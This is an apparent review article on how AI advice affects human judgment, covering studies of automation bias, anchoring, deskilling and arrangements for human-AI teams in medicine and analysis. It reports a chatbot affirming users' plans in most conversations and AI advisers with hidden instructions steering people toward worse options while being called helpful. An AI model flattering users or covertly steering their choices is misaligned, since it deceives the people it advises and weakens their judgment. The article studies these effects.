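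Ordinary chatbots tend to have the opposite problem. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Some people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

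ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. People rated it much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but talking to it didn't significantly change how much they donated. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice.

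When Maier and colleagues asked the model the question directly 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversations where it suggested an amount to donate, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It had apparently adapted to the people it was talking to. There is no correct donation, so the participants can't be called biased, but an assistant that adapts this readily would be a poor check on a biased person.

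### Professionals, and simulations of them

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with little at stake. Cristofaro, Giardino and Augier (2026), in *Generative AI and cognitive biases in strategic decision-making*, gave 273 business professionals the harder task of deciding, under time pressure and great uncertainty, whether and how to enter a market. Anchoring, confirmation bias and overconfidence were lower among people who used generative AI moderately than among those who used it a little or a lot. The benefit also depended on whether people questioned and compared the AI's suggestions or accepted them with little scrutiny.

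This fits the idea that AI reduces bias when it gives people more alternatives to think about, and stops helping when they leave the thinking to it. That explanation is less certain than the pattern, because people who question an AI's suggestions may also question their own first ideas, and some of them might have shown less bias without the AI.

In one medical trial, physicians' answers became more accurate after AI advice, but a suspected bias stayed the same. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest discomfort. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both actors using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the case and could change each answer after getting advice from the 2023 version of GPT-4.

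| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |
| Difference | 16 points | 15 points |

GPT-4's advice helped both groups of physicians about equally, so the difference between them hardly changed. If bias caused that difference, GPT-4 improved the answers without correcting the bias. Goh and colleagues aren't sure that bias was the cause. An earlier study with the same videos had found physicians biased, but in this trial they did better with the Black woman. They may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or such bias may not be consistent. The trial also covered only one case.

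Other medical studies use language models in place of the people whose biases are being studied. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, simulated a clinical team with several copies of GPT-4. One played a junior doctor who jumped to conclusions, another argued against the diagnosis, a third pointed out biases and a fourth took notes. The copies discussed 16 cases, nearly all from published reports of misdiagnoses blamed on cognitive bias.

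The simulated junior doctor's first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. After discussion, the correct diagnosis was among its top two in 61 runs, or 76%. Three real doctors, given the same case descriptions, got 48%. But the real doctors had no discussion with the AI or with one another, so the study doesn't show that discussion would have corrected their biases. Pointing out biases may also not have been the important part. A simulated team with a medical specialist in place of the member who pointed out biases reached 69%, and the difference from 76% could easily be chance.

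A simulated person may also be biased in a different way from a real one. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), which had language models play biased and rational decision-makers in clinical cases, acknowledges that these simulated decision-makers may not behave exactly as theory predicts. Simulations are more informative when the question is about the models themselves. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) used simulated consultations to measure how a patient's preference for one diagnosis affects a model's diagnostic performance. They are concerned that a patient who stresses one explanation gives the model less information and may steer its reasoning. For example, someone who is sure that it's "only a muscle strain" might get a worse answer from a chatbot.

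### Correcting an answer or correcting a judgment

If an assistant has improved people's judgment, they should still do better on similar problems after it is taken away. BIT tested this at the end of its experiment by removing the chatbot and asking everyone two new questions. One offered gym memberships, with or without a decoy. The other asked how likely people were to see a film with terrible reviews if they had or had not already bought a non-refundable ticket. The groups did not differ significantly in either the decoy effect or the sunk-cost effect.

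These were weak tests of learning. The chatbot had made the decoy effect worse, so it had taught no useful lesson about decoys. In the film question, people without a ticket would have to pay about $20 to go and people with one would pay nothing more, so even someone free of the sunk-cost effect could be more willing to go if they had a ticket. People had also used the chatbot only briefly.

Longer use doesn't seem to guarantee learning either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake. Conversations with GPT-4o improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they had its help. On new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI, so boredom or harder items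 could explain some of the decline.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) did include such a group. In one of its experiments, 168 people worked on reading problems with or without AI and then did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the later problems (76% versus 89%) and skipped more. People can also repeat an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* studied this risk by having people classify tissue samples with flawed AI advice and then without any advice.

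In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less-educated participants who had used AI for a task scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on questions they later answered without it, and the researchers found no sign of harm in either education group. But the questions were about the task participants had just done, so they tested what people had understood or remembered, not whether they could handle a new problem.

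The kind of help an AI gives may matter more than the amount. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with a chatbot. Students who used an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than those who practised without one, while a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. For immediate performance, however, more direct help worked better in BIT's results, where the chatbot reduced three biases most when it gave recommendations. Improving people's immediate answers may therefore require a different assistant from improving their later judgment.

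Few experiments directly measure whether AI makes people less biased when they later decide without it. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) is unusual in using AI to improve the decisions people make without it. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes testing people's judgment months after practice, without the assistant and on topics they haven't practised. To measure bias, researchers could combine this test with BIT's method of changing one irrelevant detail, and include a group that never used AI.

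In some jobs, it is enough to correct the answer without reducing the person's own bias. If software calculates the chance of cancer after every positive screening test, patients benefit even if their doctors would still neglect the base rate on their own. But those doctors would struggle to notice if the software used the wrong base rate, because checking its answer takes the same judgment that the software had replaced.

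## New errors that machine advice brings

A doctor who relies on a program can make mistakes they would have avoided alone. The best known is automation bias, which means accepting the program's output despite evidence against it. Anchoring can do similar harm by pulling the doctor's estimate towards the program's number. Some critics of human-machine teams therefore argue that a machine partner replaces old biases with new ones.

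### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to do this for 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from an AI program. In each round they did half of the images under time pressure.

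Automation bias and anchoring are hard to tell apart because both move the final answer towards the program's. Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often experts who had been right without the program switched to a wrong answer after the program gave a wrong prediction. The rate was about 7%, and earlier medical studies had found 6% to 11%.

For anchoring, they measured how far the program's number pulled the experts' estimates, whether or not it was right. A common measure is the weight of advice:

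(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight is the change in the expert's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice, so it can't be calculated when the gap is zero. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a statistical model that treats each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the program's. The program's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own.

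This probably shouldn't be called a bias. The number in classic anchoring experiments is irrelevant, but here it was a useful estimate, and the experts were more accurate overall when they had it. Rosbach and colleagues themselves note that giving advice a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent.

The 7% is better evidence of harm, but the experts never did a second round without AI. Some of their correct estimates might have become wrong anyway, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

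Time pressure led the experts to give the program more weight. It made the errors from automation bias larger but not more frequent. Experts with more experience relied on the program less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

Skill doesn't always protect people from these errors, however. The Transmitter, an online neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 mammography readers in which the six most skilled detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers is a very small sample, and if the researchers chose them for their high scores without the software, some of the drop could also be because those scores were partly lucky.

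### When the machine has the same bias as its user

A program can learn a wrong base rate from its training data. Suppose a set of symptoms is twice as common in dengue fever as in influenza. During an outbreak in which the two diseases are equally common, a patient with those symptoms has a 67% chance of having dengue. In an ordinary year with 50 cases of influenza for each case of dengue, the chance is 2 / (2 + 50), or about 4%. A program trained only on outbreak data would still estimate 67%, and a user who neglects base rates would have little reason to object.

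Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested this combination on 46 members of the public. Participants used ten vague symptoms to diagnose invented patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their own. Each participant used two versions of a prototype screening tool, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases.

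The researchers measured base-rate neglect by how often people chose each disease, since someone who allowed for base rates would choose the cold most often and dengue least often. They also measured how often people kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right.

People were worse at judging when to rely on the AI with the unbalanced version, and the tool's bias and their base-rate neglect reinforced each other. People's reliance improved over time with the balanced version. The same kind of tool can therefore worsen or reduce a human bias, depending on its data. The experiment was small and the researchers deliberately built in the bias, so it can't show how common the problem is in real medical software. They also decided to examine changes over time only after registering their plan, so those results are more exploratory.

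Biases can also pass from people to machines and back. In 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported such feedback loops in judgments of emotion, motion and other people. A machine that learns from slightly biased answers can become more biased than the people who gave them. If people label 55 of every 100 ambiguous faces "sad", a program that can't tell those faces apart will match the most labels by calling all 100 sad.

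What happens next depends on how much people follow the machine. Suppose its bias is k times that of the people it learned from, and its users then move a share w of the way from their own bias to the machine's. Their new bias is:

old bias × (1 + w × (k − 1))

With k = 1.5 and w = 0.4, the bias grows by 20% each time developers retrain the machine on its users' answers. A bias of 5 percentage points becomes about 12 after five rounds. With k = 0.5 and the same w, it shrinks by 20% a round, to less than 2 points. The model is invented, and real people's biases wouldn't grow so regularly, but it shows that a loop can correct a bias as well as amplify it, and that the danger depends on developers training the machine on people's judgments. If they trained a dengue program on blood tests instead, its users' mistakes couldn't enter its training data.

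### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can avoid a mistake by declining to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether they still decline to answer when an AI answer is available.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, some could ask Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company StepFun. Later experiments reused wrong answers the model had given. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

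The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

| Experiment | People | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

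In experiment 3, without money at stake, people without AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. People with AI declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. Since right answers also fell, the AI must have led people to give wrong answers to some questions they could have got right, as well as to questions they would have declined.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions so that the AI would nearly always be wrong. Language models learn mostly from text, and few people write about the colour of a cartoon turtle, so the model tended to invent an answer. This rules out the explanation that people declined to answer less often because the AI had given them the right answer. It also means that the fall in accuracy can't be generalized to AI advice as a whole. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often got the same questions right, apart from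 the hardest one. Nobody has tested whether people would say "I don't know" just as rarely if the advice were usually correct.

Choosing to answer was reasonable given what people believed. They didn't know the questions were traps, and chatbots are often right about films. They stood to win or lose 10 cents, so answering made sense if they had more than a 50% chance of being right, and they were about 74% confident. Their mistake was to believe the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but greater trust in the answer would produce the same results.

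People may not notice when advice is designed to mislead them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about personal decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of people called one of these advisers helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

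### Experts who followed a coin flip

In those experiments the advice was wrong. But much expert work involves choosing between two defensible options, so nobody can find a mistake afterwards. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report an October 2026 trial, run for Anthropic, that measured how far experts defer to an AI on such choices.

They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Participants spent about an hour working with Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they had to make:

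- measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms' adjusted levels of output or their changes over time;
- assess all the members' farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- weight farms by production or count each one equally;
- recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but participants didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly for its option and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

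On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. But on 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so the agent often supplied an opinion where they had none.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent still influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. Using only the agent's four assigned positions, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They hadn't planned this analysis.

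Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They weren't necessarily deceiving themselves, since someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally give it as the reason, and the researchers can't tell who was persuaded and who just went along. Asking experts how they reached a decision is therefore a poor way to find out how much an AI influenced it.

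The trial probably overstates what an ordinary agent would do, because its agent had instructions to take a side. All participants worked on a single task with synthetic data, in a field new to them, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started.

### Why similar choices are a problem

These choices become a problem when many analysts take the same suggestion. No single choice was an error, so a reviewer who checks the work of an analyst who measured yield per hectare because the agent suggested it won't find a mistake.

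In the trial, coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly across the options, but outside it, everyone who uses the same model is likely to get the same suggestion. KIberblick reports that when the researchers did not assign the agent a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts followed each of four shared suggestions 86% of the time, independently of the others, about 55% of them (0.86⁴) would make the same four choices. If they tossed coins, about 6% would make any particular set of four choices.

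Readers could then mistake a model's tendency to choose one method for agreement among experts. Suppose one method suggests the programme works and an equally good one suggests it doesn't. If a hundred analysts split evenly between the methods, readers can see that the answer is uncertain. If 86 of them use the first method because their agent usually recommends it, the question looks nearly settled.

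Similar choices also reduce the benefit of asking more people. If each of n experts has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is:

r + (1 − r) / n

A shared adviser makes people's mistakes more alike, so averaging their judgments removes less of the error. If 100 experts have equally variable and unrelated errors, the variance of their average error is 0.01 times that of a single expert. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the figure is 0.505, so the hundred experts together are about as accurate as two independent ones.

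Some evidence of this narrowing comes from AI working alone. In *AI “Errors”* (2026), AI models repeated a study that 164 human teams had carried out. The models mostly used a narrow set of methods, so their results varied much less than the human teams' did. On complex tasks, their estimates also differed systematically from the humans'. When several methods are equally good, less variation makes the results look more certain than the data justify, though it could be welcome if it came from avoiding bad methods.

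### Losing skill

Some analysts delegate so much work that they can no longer judge it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output, so they finished less. The study can't establish that delegation caused the invalid solutions, because it had only 20 participants and they chose how much to delegate.

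Over the longer term, people may lose skills they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among specialists in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish clinics had introduced software that marks possible growths during colonoscopies, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI before the software arrived with 648 done without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

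The doctors were experienced, so a beginner's failure to learn does not explain the result. But the study did not randomly assign clinics or patients, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and a change in the doctors' workload could also have contributed. The result fits the short experiments in which people did worse on reading problems or news items after an AI's help ended, although those experiments tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks.

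Whether lost skill outweighs the machine's help depends on how often people have to work without the machine. Suppose software raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, and relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Patients benefit overall if the software is on in more than 6 / (6 + 8), or about 43%, of examinations. A hospital that always has it on could accept the loss more easily, but its doctors would be less able to notice what the software missed.

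### When deferring is right

People defer less when mistakes cost them something. In the film experiments, the chance to win or lose 10 cents reduced how often people asked for the AI's answer, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3. People with AI also got more answers right when money was at stake:

| Experiment | No money at stake | Money at stake |
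|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | 7% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to. That seems right, but the incentives recovered only part of the loss, since people without AI got 27% to 33% right when money was at stake. Larger incentives might recover more, but they might do little for experts who already care about getting the answer right and don't realize they are deferring to the AI.

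A more basic reply is that deferring to a better adviser is often sensible. Take again the radiologist who is right on 70% of scans and the program that is right on 90%, with independent errors. If the radiologist always defers, she will abandon a right answer on 7 scans in every 100 and correct a wrong one on 27. A researcher who counted only the abandoned right answers would report an automation bias rate of 7%, although deferring was the best option for a radiologist who didn't know which scans the program got wrong. Studies of automation bias therefore need to count the corrections too.

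The Anthropic trial also had apparent benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI but only 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. All 50 participants in the randomized trial had the agent, so the randomization can't show that the agent caused these differences. If it did, many organizations would gladly accept more uniform choices in return for far fewer serious mistakes.

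That exchange is bad when the organization is paying for an independent opinion. A patient who asks a second doctor to look at a scan wants to know whether someone else would reach the same conclusion. If both doctors follow the same program, the patient learns little more from their agreement than from the program's answer alone.

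## Ways of arranging the work that help or hurt

In the two experiments below that allow a direct comparison, access to the AI changed people's accuracy more than the way the work was arranged did. But a difference of a few points between arrangements can determine whether a team does better or worse than its machine alone. The experiments therefore give only partial support to some researchers' view that the results of human-machine teams depend more on how the partners share the work than on pairing them.

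### Judging before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees a program's diagnosis first may anchor on it. The simplest remedy is for the doctor to record a diagnosis before looking at the program's, then decide whether to change their own.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. This table gives their accuracy on the abnormalities that radiologists were least likely to disagree about:

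| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's findings at once | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy fell by about 2 points when the AI was right and rose by about 4 when it was wrong, so on these figures judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time (2 / (2 + 4)). This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The estimates are rough because there were so few radiologists, and overall accuracy hardly differed between the two arrangements (91% and 90%, against 94% for the AI alone).

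Judging first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But the people who judged first barely used the AI, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers.

A trial with physicians didn't find a benefit either. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customized GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticized both. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The 3-point gap in final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI alone scored 87%.

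The order also affected the AI. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when the physician had answered first, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 answered first. This is a good reason to get the model's answer first.

### Using a second person to break ties

Having people judge before they see the AI's answer may be more useful if someone else settles the disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

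For yes-or-no questions, this is a majority vote that skips the third vote when the first two match. If each person is right with probability p, the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is:

p² + 2p(1 − p)m

The first term covers cases that both people would get right. The second covers cases that the machine and only one of the people would get right. Two radiologists who are each right on 70% of scans and a program that is right on 80% would together be right on 82.6%. Once the program is right on more than about 84.5%, it does better alone than with the radiologists.

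Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrests. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by about 4.5 points on average. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people given its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's mistakes less often than people given advice did (47% against 80%), but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

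The researchers recombined answers that people had already given, so they haven't shown how well the procedure works in a clinic. The procedure also uses more labour than ordinary advice, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. A hospital could have junior doctors read every scan and have its best specialists read only the ties.

### Making people think before they accept

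Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "time-outs" to slow people down before important decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that similar methods, such as making people request AI advice or wait while it loads, can reduce overreliance on that advice. These methods can improve decisions, but Fogliato and colleagues note that they also take extra time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns in its review of earlier work that people may also dislike them.

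Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. None of the three methods of forcing participants to think reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations. The methods were especially ineffective for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

A pause gives people time but no new information, which may also be why BIT's reflective chatbot did so little. Making the machine's answer easy to check might work better. In five studies with 731 people, also described in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, a program that displays a nodule beside the same spot on last year's scan lets a radiologist check in seconds whether the nodule has grown.

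A 30-second pause on each of 100 scans takes 50 minutes. If the radiologist and the program disagree on 38 of them, pausing only for those takes 19 minutes.

### Sending each case to the person or the machine

Delegation removes the problem of weighing advice, because only one party decides each case. A common rule lets the program decide when its confidence is above some threshold and sends the rest to a person. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of scans of every kind, and the program's confidence matches how often it is right:

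| Program's confidence | Scans | Program right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 70 |

If the radiologist reads only the 20 scans with 55% confidence, the total correct is 57 + 15 + 14 = 86, which is better than either the radiologist or the machine alone. If the radiologist also reads the scans with 75% confidence, the total falls to 85. The best threshold is therefore 70%, the radiologist's own accuracy.

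Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a rule with members of the public, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the chance that each statement was true. In a first round with 1,501 people, participants did better than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants:

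| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw every AI estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | about 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's estimates improved people's accuracy by about 3.5 points, and letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about added another 2.6. Only this second arrangement was more accurate than the AI alone. Showing people the estimates for the cases left to them added almost nothing. Most of the benefit came from keeping people out of the cases where the AI was confident, because they gave its estimate too little weight there. In the first round, they also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was most unsure.

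The advantage over the AI alone was 1.6 points with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best rule would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Under the rule, nobody catches the machine's confident mistakes. In the invented example, 3 of the 60 scans with 95% confidence go out with a wrong answer. The rule also fails if the confidence figures are wrong, as they may be after a hospital changes its scanner. A hospital could guard against this by also giving radiologists a random sample of the confident cases.

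Rules for dividing work between a person and a machine may do better when they use more than a general measure of each one's ability. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) found that a rule that used the data from each case did significantly better than one that relied only on models of how the person and the machine usually perform.

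### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial used AI both to sort mammograms and to help radiologists read them. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on how likely cancer seemed, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women, whom the trial randomly assigned to the two groups in 2021 and 2022:

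| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Interim results had already shown 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. That is roughly 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2.

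The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings matters because these are the ones that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. It was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI-supported screening wasn't more than 20% worse on this measure.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Applying the rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives roughly 340 cancers found by screening with AI and 260 without it, and about 82 and 93, respectively, that appeared between screenings. AI-supported screening found about 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The next screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and some might never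 have caused harm.

Even so, doing at least as well as two radiologists with little more than half the reading is a strong result. It is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy, because no group used AI alone. The trial can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking them. The result fits the signs in *AutoAnalysis* that teams do better when they divide the labour.

### Training the machine on cases people miss

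Developers usually train a program to be as accurate as possible alone, but the most accurate program isn't always the best partner. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70 scans out of 100, and a hospital can choose between two programs that are each right on 80:

| | Both right | Only the program right | Only the radiologist right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
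| Program B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

A team that always chose correctly between the two answers would be right on 80 scans with program A and on all 100 with program B. A team that tossed a coin whenever the answers differed would be right on 75 with either program. Training a program to catch what people miss therefore helps only if the team can settle disagreements better than chance. To do better than program B alone, the team would have to choose correctly in more than 30 of the 50 disagreements.

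Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people and AI need to make different mistakes to work well together. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing people an AI's confidence helped them trust it appropriately but had little effect on the accuracy of their decisions. The paper suggests this was because people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases, so knowing when to doubt the AI was of little use.

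There is much less direct evidence that training models specifically to complement human skills helps. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) mentions research on such training, but itself examines a simpler question, how the person and the model each balance two kinds of mistake. For instance, if radiologists miss cancers but rarely raise false alarms, their hospital could set the program to flag more scans. Both approaches require good records of where people fail, and both may make the program less accurate alone, which would be a problem if the hospital later wanted to use it without a radiologist.

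### Teaching people where the machine is weak

A radiologist who knows which kinds of scans a program often gets wrong can judge those scans herself and accept the program's answers on the rest. Suppose the program is right on 85 of 90 ordinary scans but only 5 of 10 scans with scars from surgery, while the radiologist is right on 70% of both kinds. If she uses her own answers only for the scarred scans, 92 of the 100 scans are read correctly, up from 90 with the program alone.

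Tobias Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the performance of people and AI in a dynamic control task. Berger, Burton and colleagues cite this work when they argue for giving people more chances to learn. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) also found that telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses helped them trust it appropriately. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that knowing these strengths and weaknesses is more useful than technical details of how the AI reached its answer.

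But people can know a rule and still misapply it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) used examples to teach people when to rely on a simulated AI, whose weak areas were unusually easy to understand. Some participants applied the rules incorrectly even when the rules were on the screen.

This suggests that if a hospital can describe a weakness in the program precisely, it should send those cases straight to the radiologist. Training radiologists is more useful for weaknesses that software can't easily recognize. Someone also has to update the training whenever the program changes, or radiologists will keep overruling it for mistakes it no longer makes.

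### How to test an arrangement locally

A hospital needs to test the arrangements itself, because the best one depends on how accurate its radiologists and program are and which scans each gets wrong. It should compare the radiologists alone, the program alone and the team on the same set of scans, whose diagnoses it can later confirm. Different radiologists can read the scans with and without the program, or the same radiologists can read them both ways, with a long enough gap in between to forget the scans.

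*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared unassisted people, AI alone, and people working with AI in reviewing a type of court ruling that a judge can make when a defendant doesn't respond. The AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every legal requirement they checked, but people working with the AI generally did better than either.

Recording people's first answers shows which ones the machine changed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams answered before seeing any AI guesses, then chose a final answer. But the veterinary radiologists used the AI less when they had to judge first. If a hospital doesn't plan to require a first judgment in everyday work, its trial also needs a group that skips that step.

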